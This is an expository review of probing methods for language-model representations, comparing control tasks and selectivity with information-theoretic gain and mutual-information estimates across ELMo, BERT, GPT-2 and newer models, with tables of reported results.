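Researchers often probe every layer of a network and conclude that the highest-scoring layer represents the property best. Several groups had found that probes tagged words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Peters and colleagues took such results as evidence that lower layers represent syntax better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added a random encoder. Its LSTM layers were untrained, but it kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which may partly explain why it scored higher than the untrained networks of Zhang and Bowman.

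Each cell in the table shows accuracy minus control accuracy, and the result, which is selectivity. Hewitt and Liang report the accuracies and selectivities, and the control accuracies are the difference between the two.

| Probe | Random encoder | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, tagging | 96.3 − 75.7 = 20.6 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 |
| MLP-1, tagging | 97.1 − 95.5 = 1.6 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.0 − 88.2 = 8.8 |
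| Bilinear, edges | 79.9 − 84.2 = −4.3 | 89.7 − 83.0 = 6.7 | 84.5 − 78.3 = 6.2 |
| MLP-1, edges | 86.5 − 95.5 = −9.0 | 92.5 − 93.5 = −1.0 | 89.5 − 88.1 = 1.4 |

With a linear probe, the first layer is 0.6 points ahead in tagging accuracy, but the second layer is 5.4 points ahead in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang explain both differences by word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech, especially in combination with other clues. The first layer is closer to the word vectors at the network's input, so a probe may be able to identify words more easily from it. The first layer's higher accuracy could therefore come from better access to word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

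The control accuracies fit this explanation. They fall from the random encoder to the first layer and again to the second, for all four combinations of probe and task. Selectivity changes less consistently. Hewitt and Liang write that all their probes were more selective on the second layer, but the bilinear probe was slightly less selective there, because its accuracy on real edges fell more than its control accuracy. This difference of half a point may well be chance, as the same default bilinear probe on the first layer scores 89.0% in one of their experiments and 89.7% in another.

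From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 on control tags. The whole gain in selectivity therefore comes from the loss of word identity, and does not mean that the second layer contains more information about parts of speech. The results do suggest that a probe on the second layer has less opportunity to use a table of words, and still tags almost as well. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* rightly says that the result "merely reopens the question" of which layer is better.

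An MLP probe scored 97.1% on the random encoder and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Under the usual rule that a representation must beat the random baseline, this would be no evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang disagree because the probe memorised much more easily from the random encoder. They argue that probes on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so those probes must use something ELMo learned in training.

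This argument is plausible, but "must" is too strong. The MLP still gave the right random tag to 88.2% of the words on the second layer, so word identity was still largely accessible there. A control task with one label per word type also cannot detect whether a probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected of probes on untrained networks. But their finding that untrained networks preserve more information about neighbouring words than trained ones supports Hewitt and Liang's conclusion. If the second layer is worse for both kinds of memorising but equally good for tagging, it probably contains other information that helps the probe.

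On edges, by contrast, both trained layers beat the random encoder by at least 3 points in accuracy with either probe, and by a wider margin in selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang conclude that comparing probes to thermometers is misleading. They prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Pimentel and co-authors later accepted that probes can memorise but denied that this counts against them. If they are right, nearly every selectivity score in these tables would mean something different.

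### The same test on newer models

ELMo is now an old model, and it has only two layers from which to draw a trend. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied control tasks to 25 language models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to ("walk" for "walked"). For the control task, they gave each word form a random label.

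Linear probes again identified the lexeme less accurately in deeper layers. Their accuracy was 80% to 100% in the early layers of the English models, and it fell most steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. They identified inflection with over 90% accuracy at most depths in every language except Turkish, where accuracy was slightly lower. This agrees with what Hewitt and Liang inferred from ELMo, that a deeper layer can lose information about word identity while keeping much of the grammar.

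Linear probes were also more selective on average than MLPs, even though the MLPs had only 64 hidden units. Size cannot explain this for lexemes, because a 64-unit MLP has fewer weights than a linear probe on the same vectors when there are more than about 75 labels, and a language has far more lexemes than that. The hidden layer may not account for the whole difference either, because the linear probe was trained to minimise squared error with a penalty on large weights, while the MLP had a softmax output.

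Li and Subramani interpret the MLPs' lower selectivity as a sign that extra capacity picks up spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure. Lower selectivity alone does not establish this, because selectivity also falls when a probe gets better at finding real structure but improves even more at memorising. On lexemes, the MLPs were slightly more accurate than the linear probes at most depths.

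Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero in every language, which Li and Subramani attribute mostly to surface correlations. The task itself makes low selectivity likely, because a word form nearly always belongs to one lexeme. "Walked" has the same label in almost every sentence, as it would in a control task. A probe can therefore solve both tasks by memorising the label of each word form, which leaves almost no difference between the two scores, however well the model represents its vocabulary.

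## Why would the best-scoring probe be the right one?

Hewitt and Liang's most accurate probe for dependency edges, MLP-2, also got 92% of the outputs right on the control task. They saw this capacity to memorise as a reason for caution. Pimentel and colleagues replied that a researcher should always use the probe that does best on the real task, however complex it is. They derive this rule mathematically from a definition of what a probe measures. An awkward consequence of that definition is that a trained network's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the original sentence does.

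### Mutual information

Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about a property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally and define the amount as mutual information, a quantity from information theory measured in bits.

Let *T* be the tag of a word drawn at random from a text, and *R* the word's representation. Someone who has seen neither the word nor its representation is uncertain about the tag, and entropy measures this uncertainty:

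*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*), summed over all tags *t*.

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of words with the tag *t*. The English corpus that Pimentel and colleagues used has 16 tags. If they were equally common, the entropy would be 4 bits, but some are much more common than others, so the entropy is 3.61 bits.

The conditional entropy *H*(*T*|*R*) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the representation. If half of all vectors settled the tag and the other half left two equally likely tags, the conditional entropy would be half a bit. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

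*I*(*T*;*R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*R*).

This definition assumes an ideal reader who knows the true probability of every tag given every vector, no matter how much computation that takes. Nobody knows these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the conditional entropy with a probe.

### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

A probe assigns its own probabilities *q*(*t*|*r*) to the tags, as an approximation of the true probabilities *p*(*t*|*r*). Its expected cross-entropy on new text is the average of −log₂ *q*(*t*|*r*), which splits into two parts:

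average of −log₂ *q*(*t*|*r*) = average of −log₂ *p*(*t*|*r*) + average of log₂ [*p*(*t*|*r*) / *q*(*t*|*r*)].

The first part is the conditional entropy. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match exactly and positive otherwise. So

cross-entropy = *H*(*T*|*R*) + KL.

Suppose that words with a certain vector are nouns 90% of the time and verbs 10% of the time. The entropy of their tags is 0.47 bits, and no probe can get a lower average cross-entropy on them. A probe that assigns a probability of 70% to noun and 30% to verb has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits. The extra 0.17 bits are the KL divergence between the true distribution and the probe's.

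Because the KL divergence is never negative, a probe's cross-entropy is never below the conditional entropy, except by luck on a small test set. Subtracting it from the entropy of the tags therefore gives a lower bound:

*I*(*T*;*R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − cross-entropy.

On English tagging, the best probe that Pimentel and colleagues found for BERT's vectors had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, so the vectors contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would show only that they contain at least 3.11 bits. Both lower bounds can be true, but the better probe's is more informative. That is the only reason to prefer it, and the calculation does not include the probe's size.

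Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the tags, so the true value lies between the best probe's estimate of 3.38 bits and the entropy of 3.61 bits. A better probe could therefore raise the estimate by at most 0.23 bits.

### Which score counts

The best-scoring probe in this argument is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text, and it need not be the largest. Overfitting already counts against a probe, because it leads to confident mistakes on new text, which raise cross-entropy sharply. A word whose correct tag gets a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the total, so one such word in every 20 adds about half a bit to the average. With little training data, a small probe may well have the lowest cross-entropy.

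Type memorisation, by contrast, improves the score. Pimentel and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, and they criticise control tasks for penalising it.

Accuracy cannot replace cross-entropy here. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) compared probes on parts of BERT's vectors. One probe, which assumed that the vectors of each class follow a bell curve, tended to be more accurate than the paper's new probes, but its estimates of mutual information were often negative. When it used 250 of the 768 numbers in each vector, its average estimate was about −62 times the entropy of the property. True mutual information is never negative, so a negative lower bound is correct but useless. The probe often predicted the right label, but when it was wrong, it gave the right label far too little probability.

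### Has the probe only learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because they see learning the task and estimating the information in the representation as the same thing. A probe learns the task by bringing its probabilities closer to the true ones, and the closer they are, the better it estimates that information.

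Choosing the best-scoring probe is correct if we want to know the mutual information between a single representation and the property being probed. At test time, the probe receives only the vector, so what it memorised in training can help only if the vector contains enough information to identify which memorised answer applies. A good score therefore cannot overstate the information in the vector, even if the network is untrained.

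Comparing two representations is harder. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by writing the same equation in another order:

cross-entropy = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*;*R*) + KL.

The entropy of the tags is fixed, so one probe can have a lower cross-entropy than another either because its representation contains more information about the tags or because it has learned its task better. Suppose one representation leaves 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the tag and its probe adds 0.20 bits of error, while another leaves 0.25 bits and its probe adds 0.02. The cross-entropies are 0.30 and 0.27, so the second probe scores better although its representation contains less information. Each score gives a valid lower bound on the information in its representation, but the representation with the higher bound doesn't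 always contain more information.

Zhu and Rudzicz are therefore right that a difference in scores has two possible causes. But a very low cross-entropy by itself always means that the representation contains a lot of information, because even a probe that learns its task perfectly cannot get below the uncertainty that the representation leaves.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a baseline, but they build theirs differently. A control task keeps the representation and replaces the labels. A control function, written **c**, keeps the labels and replaces the representation with a stripped version, **c**(*R*). By the data processing inequality, the stripped version cannot contain more information about the tag than the original:

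*I*(*T*;*R*) ≥ *I*(*T*;**c**(*R*)).

The difference between the two is the gain:

gain = *I*(*T*;*R*) − *I*(*T*;**c**(*R*)) = *H*(*T*|**c**(*R*)) − *H*(*T*|*R*).

In their experiments, the control function removes the context by replacing each representation with a fixed vector for its word type, so every occurrence of "love" gets the same vector. The gain is then the information that the representation adds beyond the word type. In "love is blind", "love" is a noun, but it can also be a verb, and the gain measures how much the context helps to decide between the two.

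The researcher already knows which word each vector came from, so they don't need to compute the map from representations to word types. They train one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the fixed word vectors, then subtract the BERT probe's cross-entropy from the word probe's. In English, the word probe had a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits and the BERT probe 0.23, so the estimated gain was 0.16 bits.

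The lower bound does not survive this subtraction. Each cross-entropy is too high by its probe's KL divergence, so

estimated gain = true gain + KL of the word probe − KL of the BERT probe.

If the two errors are equal, they cancel out. Otherwise, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the word alone leaves 0.20 bits of uncertainty and the full BERT representation leaves 0.15, so the true gain is 0.05. A good word probe might score 0.23 and a poor BERT probe 0.36, which gives an estimated gain of −0.13 bits. If a poor word probe scored 0.50 and a good BERT probe 0.20, the estimate would be 0.30, six times the true value.

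True gain is never negative, so a negative estimate must be wrong, but there is no such sign when an estimate is too high. Pimentel and colleagues prove that the true gain lies between the estimate minus the word probe's KL divergence and the estimate plus the BERT probe's. Computing either divergence requires the true probabilities, which are unknown, so these limits are unknown too. They sensibly advise making both probes as good as possible, but this doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the gain. A better BERT probe always improves the estimate of BERT's mutual information, but it can make the estimate of the gain worse if the word probe doesn't improve as well.

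### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT. They used annotated corpora in eleven languages, with training sets ranging from about 3,000 words in Marathi to nearly 1.2 million in Czech. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings, including the number and size of the hidden layers. They picked the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and reported its cross-entropy on separate test data.

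The main baseline was fastText, which gives each word type one vector, learned from the letter sequences inside words and the words around them. Besides part-of-speech tagging, Pimentel and colleagues tested dependency labelling, in which the probe receives the vectors of a word and its head and predicts the relation between them. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love", so context should matter more for this task than for tagging.

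The table gives cross-entropies in bits for tagging, and the gains of BERT over fastText for both tasks. The percentages are shares of the labels' entropy. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Language | Tagging, BERT | Tagging, fastText | Gain, tagging | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
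| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
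| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

For tagging, BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the gain was never more than 9%. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language, but the largest, in English, was only about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does, and that tagging is not a very informative probing task.

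How small these gains are depends on what we compare them with. The English gain on dependency labels is 12% of the total entropy of 4.48 bits. But fastText left only 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT removed more than half of it. Accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. On English tagging, accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, so BERT halved the errors. The baseline already solves most of the tagging task, so even a perfect representation could have gained at most 0.39 bits over it.

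The figures for the smallest corpora are also uncertain. The Marathi test set has only 412 words, so one probe's confident errors on just six words could account for the whole gain of 0.14 bits.

If the word type can be recovered from BERT's vectors, they contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText's, even when the gain is negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. In Turkish, the fastText probe's result implies that the word type alone carries at least 3.03 − 0.23 = 2.80 bits of information about the tag. BERT's vectors must then contain at least 2.80 bits too, so the fastText probe gives a better estimate of their information than the 2.67 bits estimated from BERT's own probe.

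The study also used a baseline that gave each word type its own arbitrary vector, which the probe could adjust during training. Like fastText, this baseline identifies only the word, so in theory the gain over each should be the same. In Tamil, however, the estimated gain was −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over the arbitrary vectors. The gains differ because the Tamil corpus has only about 6,300 words of training text, so many test words are new to the probe. With arbitrary vectors, the probe can only guess the tags of new words, but fastText gives similar vectors to similar words, so the probe can generalise. The experiment therefore measured how easily a probe can learn from the vectors as well as how much information they contain.

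### The sentence already contains the information

Pimentel and colleagues assume that a network never gives the same vector to tokens from different sentences or from different positions in one sentence. They call this assumption mild. There are infinitely many possible vectors, far more than there are sentences, so two tokens are extremely unlikely to get exactly the same one. Under this assumption, they prove that a sentence's representation contains exactly as much information about a word's tag as the sentence itself does.

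The proof applies the data processing inequality in both directions. Let *S* be the sentence and *R* its representation.

1. The network computes *R* from *S* without any other input, so *R* cannot contain more information about the tag than *S*: *I*(*T*;*S*) ≥ *I*(*T*;*R*).
2. Every sentence has its own representation, so some function maps each representation back to its sentence. This function also only processes its input, so *S* cannot contain more information than *R*: *I*(*T*;*R*) ≥ *I*(*T*;*S*).
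3. Both can be true only if *I*(*T*;*R*) = *I*(*T*;*S*).

The same reasoning applies to the vector of a single token, because a vector that occurs only once identifies its whole sentence. It also applies to every layer of a network, and to an untrained network if its vectors are unique. Perfect probes would then measure the same number for both of ELMo's layers and a random encoder, and the differences that Hewitt and Liang found between them would disappear.

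With perfect probes, the gain over the word type is the information that the sentence adds about the tag once we know the word. It depends on how ambiguous words are in a language and how well the context resolves the ambiguity, so it would be the same for BERT, ELMo and any other network that gives different sentences different representations. As Pimentel and colleagues point out, we would therefore learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell repeat in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) that a complex probe with infinite data would estimate the information in the sentence, which does not meaningfully inform us about the representation.

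### Do networks really keep every sentence apart?

The result depends on the uniqueness assumption, for which Pimentel and colleagues gave only an informal argument. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only Transformers, the design behind many current language models. In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The paper shows that two different prompts almost surely have different vectors at their last token.

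Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the distance between the vectors of two prompts as a function of the network's weights. Because the network consists of smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the vectors differ, and then show that training by gradient descent does not move the weights into that set. They also made billions of comparisons across six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

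The proof does not cover BERT, where each token's vector depends on the text on both sides. In a decoder-only model, a token's vector can depend only on the text up to that token, so the equal-information result means that the vector contains as much information as that part of the text, not the whole sentence. In "love is blind", "love" comes first and its vector cannot depend on the two words after it, so the vector contains no more information about the word's part of speech than the word type does, however good the network is.

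Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues deliberately ignored. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families and found no two prompts with the same vector, either in full precision or when the vectors were rounded to 8 bits per number. With 4 bits, a modest number of prompts coincided, mostly in deeper layers. The assumption is thus safe for most probing experiments. But von Strauss also found that the pairs of prompts that are hardest to tell apart become even harder to distinguish as the text gets longer. Two vectors can be different and still be so close that a probe has little chance of learning the difference.

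Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's vectors at one layer. It goes through the text from left to right and tries vocabulary items until one produces the observed vector. A probe could use this algorithm to recover the sentence and then run an excellent tagger on it. The probe would have a very low cross-entropy and would give a good estimate of mutual information, but all the grammatical analysis would come from the tagger.

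### What should a probe measure instead?

Pimentel and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in a representation is "nonsensical", because we know in advance that the representation contains as much syntactic information as the sentence. They accept that a network may make this information easier to extract, and they recommend that researchers study this instead. Researchers would first have to define ease of extraction, which they did not attempt in that paper. They warn that counting a probe's layers is not enough, since an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough.

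This conclusion weakens their advice to use the best-scoring probe. The advice follows from the aim of estimating mutual information, which by their own theorem is the same for every network that gives different sentences different representations. Their argument doesn't show that the best-scoring probe is the right one for measuring how easily information can be extracted. A probe powerful enough to recover the sentence and parse it would score equally well whether the representation made extraction easy or difficult.

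Hewitt, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but draw the opposite conclusion about probing, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They give the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and readable versions have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information assumes unlimited computation, which in this example is enough to break the code without the key. Anyone who wants to know the topic would still prefer the readable version, because it has already been decrypted. Similarly, BERT can do useful work on a sentence by making its grammar more accessible.

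They make the same point by imagining a system that assigns a different whole number to every sentence. The number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does. But a probe would need something like a list of all sentences to get from the number to the property, because neighbouring numbers could belong to unrelated sentences.

These examples show that mutual information misses what most researchers want to learn from a probe, but they don't show how to measure it. Hewitt and colleagues propose counting only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract, which they call V-information, a term from earlier work by other researchers. Other proposals measure description length or the amount of data a probe needs. Under all of these proposals, the result depends on a limit that the researcher sets, which Pimentel and colleagues wanted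 to avoid.

Hewitt and colleagues also observe that, in practice, measuring the gain is the same procedure as comparing with a baseline. The eleven-language results are therefore still useful if we drop the claim that they estimate mutual information. The Turkish result then means that, with that amount of training data, the probes could predict tags more easily from fastText's vectors than from BERT's. A negative gain is no longer paradoxical, because processing can make a property harder to extract. One likely reason fastText did better is that Pimentel and colleagues used separate fastText vectors for each language but one BERT model for all eleven.

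The same problem occurs outside probing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the principle that deterministic processing cannot add information seems to conflict with practice. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, although by this principle it gained almost no information. They resolve the conflict by measuring what an observer with limited computing power can learn. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on testing language models with random rewards, likewise distinguishes information content from ease of extraction.

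Setting the limit is difficult, however. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which Pimentel co-authored, examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a map between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables under which changes to one have the same effect as changes to the other. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs have different vectors. In one experiment, they found a perfect match between an algorithm for a language task and randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem but may miss information that a network stores in non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no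 principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

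## Should a probe be penalised for memorising?

A probe loses a point of selectivity for every point of accuracy it gains by memorising random labels. Pimentel and colleagues agree with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a baseline, but they think selectivity penalises an ability that a good probe should have. If they are right, the linear tagging probe's 20-point lead in selectivity over the MLPs is no reason to prefer it.

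### A task that a lookup table can solve

In a control task, every occurrence of a word has the same label. Pimentel and colleagues object that this removes ambiguity, such as that of "love", which is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in real text. They argue that removing ambiguity and assigning labels at random can produce a relatively trivial task that does not look like natural language. They point out that a lookup table, which has no learned parameters, solves the task as well as possible.

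A control task doesn't need to look like language. Hewitt and Liang use it to measure how well a probe can memorise, so it helps that memorising is the only way to solve it. The task isn't trivial for a probe, which has to identify the word from a vector, whereas a lookup table receives the word itself. On a random encoder's vectors, an MLP got 95.5% of the control labels right and the linear probe only 75.7%.

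Allowing a word to have more than one control tag would not obviously improve the task. If "love" had two control tags and one were chosen at random at each occurrence, no probe could predict which, so the highest possible score would fall and the task would measure nothing new. The tag would be predictable only if it depended on the context, for example on the previous word. The task would then measure how well a probe memorises pairs of words, which would be worth knowing because an ordinary control task does not detect this kind of memorising.

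The objection is stronger against the subtraction. A lookup table gets some ambiguous words wrong on the real task but none on the control task, so its selectivity is negative. How negative depends on how ambiguous the language's words are. Zero selectivity therefore has no fixed meaning, and probes that memorise equally well in two languages can have different selectivities. This is another reason for caution about Aduah and Meyer's comparison of Igbo with five other African languages.

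Pimentel and colleagues instead propose a measure called gain, which does not have this problem. Their control function also removes context, but it does so from the vectors and keeps the real labels, so the baseline gets ambiguous words wrong too. A representation that identified only the word would have a true gain of zero in any language.

### Memorising as part of knowing a language

Pimentel and colleagues also ask, "But why should we punish memorization?" They write that much of linguistic competence is generalisation, but that memorisation also plays a key role, for example in learning words. Choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, which they consider an artificial handicap.

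The best reply is that it matters whether the model or the probe did the memorising. A language model may learn that "office" behaves like a noun from billions of words of raw text, while a probe may learn it from a few examples labelled by human annotators. Only the model's learning is evidence about the model. Selectivity does not directly penalise that learning, because the model's training contained no information about which random tag a researcher would later assign to "office". If the model marks all nouns with a common feature, a small probe can use that feature instead of memorising each noun, and will be both accurate and selective.

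This reply assumes that the model stores what it has learned in a shared form, which may not be true. French speakers have to learn the gender of many nouns individually. A model of French could give all feminine nouns a common feature, which a linear probe would find, but it could also keep a separate feature for each noun and use these one at a time to choose between "le" and "la". A probe would then have to learn the genders noun by noun from the labelled examples, just as it learns random tags, so its selectivity would be low. This would correctly indicate that the vectors do not group nouns by gender, but it would not show that the model had failed to learn the genders.

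As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, Hewitt and Liang want probes to be accurate on the real task as well as selective. Their 10-unit MLP lost 0.1 points of tagging accuracy and 12.2 points of control accuracy, a trade few people would object to. On dependency edges, however, their setting for MLP-1 lowered real accuracy by 1.8 points and raised selectivity by 6.9. They picked such settings by hand and give no rule for how much accuracy to sacrifice, whereas choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy needs no such judgement.

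Researchers can also remove the opportunity to memorise instead of penalising it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, each probe counts how often one particular letter occurs in a word, and no test word appears in the training data. The paper argues that a probe could not work out the count just by recognising the pieces into which a language model splits a word, because the same combination of pieces never occurs in both sets. A probe therefore can't succeed by memorising the counts for whole words. But single pieces may well occur in both sets, and a probe could learn how many times the letter occurs in each piece and add up the numbers. A stricter split would also ensure that no piece occurs in both sets.

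### Do the errors call for a stronger probe?

Hewitt and Liang gave two examples of results that a less selective probe might distort, and Pimentel and colleagues interpret both as reasons to use a stronger probe.

One example was the MLPs' tendency to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun (NNPS). Pimentel and colleagues reply that complex probes are more accurate overall, so researchers who prefer selective probes will misinterpret the representation more often. This reply counts every wrong tag as a misinterpretation, but Hewitt and Liang were concerned with whether the probe draws a distinction that ELMo does not. A probe can match the annotators' tags more closely and still be a worse guide to ELMo. If ELMo's vectors represented "Systems" like any other plural name, a stronger probe could still learn from the annotators' labels that this word is usually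 singular in company names, and so make fewer errors.

The claim that complex probes are more accurate also has little support in tagging, where the linear probe scored 97.2% and both MLPs 97.3%. It has better support on dependency edges, where MLP-2 scored almost five points higher than the bilinear probe. Pimentel and colleagues' criterion is cross-entropy, but Hewitt and Liang report only accuracies, so their results don't show which tagging probe that criterion would select. The NNPS errors therefore do not settle the dispute. Both papers compare the probes' tags with those of the annotators, and neither tests whether ELMo distinguishes singular from plural company names.

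In the other example, an MLP probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly on the random encoder and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to argue that the second layer had still learned something about parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues conclude instead that researchers need a more complex probe to avoid misjudging what the model has learned.

Pimentel and colleagues describe the baseline as ELMo's word type representations, or "layer zero", but Hewitt and Liang used a random encoder. It passes ELMo's word vectors through untrained LSTM layers, which mix each word with its neighbours. Vectors for word types contain no context, so a strong enough probe should eventually do better on ELMo's second layer. Because the random encoder's vectors do contain context, Pimentel and colleagues' theorem implies that a perfect probe would find no difference between them and ELMo's,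 provided that they are unique. The MLP's scores on the two are already nearly equal. A more complex probe would therefore not help anyone find out what ELMo learned.

The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the random encoder (96.3%). Pimentel and colleagues write that this shows only that the information is perhaps more accessible in ELMo, not that it is absent from the baseline. Their reading is fair, but they concede that training may have made parts of speech easier to read, which is what most people would want to know. The difference in accuracy is only 0.3 points, though, while the difference in selectivity is 10.8 points, nearly all of which comes from the control task.

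### Whose score is the control score?

The control score depends partly on how easily the probe can identify words from the vectors, although Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". With identical settings, a linear probe got 75.7% of the control labels right on the random encoder, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Hewitt and Liang rely on this dependence when they compare the layers.

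Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered the problem in a probe that has no separate classifier. The language model GPT-2 produces the label itself. They used a version of this decoder-only Transformer with 12 layers and 117 million parameters. To tag the word "brand", they gave GPT-2 the whole sentence, a separator, "brand" again and an end marker. GPT-2 then predicted the next symbol from a set of new symbols, one for each tag. Training left GPT-2 unchanged and adjusted only a prefix of 200 "virtual tokens", learned vectors placed before the text to steer the network towards the task.

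For comparison, they trained a linear probe on GPT-2's last layer and an MLP with 512 hidden units on a weighted mixture of all its layers. They also repeated every experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset parameters. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task.

| Network | Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
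|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the untrained network, prompting did hardly better than guessing, and the same happened on Li and colleagues' four other tasks. In classifying named entities, for example, prompting scored 15.91%, exactly what guessing the most common class would score, while the MLP scored 35.87%. On the trained network, prompting was the most accurate method on all five tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns little by itself and extracts what GPT-2 has learned. Judged against random baselines, it was the best of the three probes.

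The control task gave the opposite ranking, because prompting learned 74.48% of the random tags and had the lowest selectivity. To explain this, Li and colleagues question the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If it did, they reason, the probe should learn the random labels from any representation. All three probes did much worse on the untrained network, so control accuracy must also depend on the representation.

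That conclusion is right, but it does not show that prompting learns little by itself. GPT-2's own training could not have determined which random tag "brand" would receive, so the labels must have come from the examples used to train the prefix. Prompting can therefore store a great deal when it has a trained network. Its failure on the untrained network shows that the prefix needs a trained one, not that it cannot memorise. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that, because a prefix changes the processing inside the network, the noise in a random network may prevent it from learning any task. They also acknowledge that the prefix might learn the real task on its own and call for further study.

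The prompt's format may also explain part of the result. The prompt repeats the word to be tagged just before the answer, which should make the word easy to identify and its random label easier to recall. On the real task, the repetition also gives the probe better access to the context. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the ordinary vector for "brand" cannot depend on the words after it, but the repeated "brand" comes after the whole sentence. This may partly explain the prompting probe's higher accuracy.

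Randomising a network can make it harder or easier for a probe to memorise. An untrained GPT-2 made control labels harder to learn than the trained model did, while a random encoder built from ELMo made them easier to learn than ELMo's trained layers did. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters. A researcher therefore can't assume that memorising is as easy with a random baseline as with the trained network, or even assume which of the two makes it easier.

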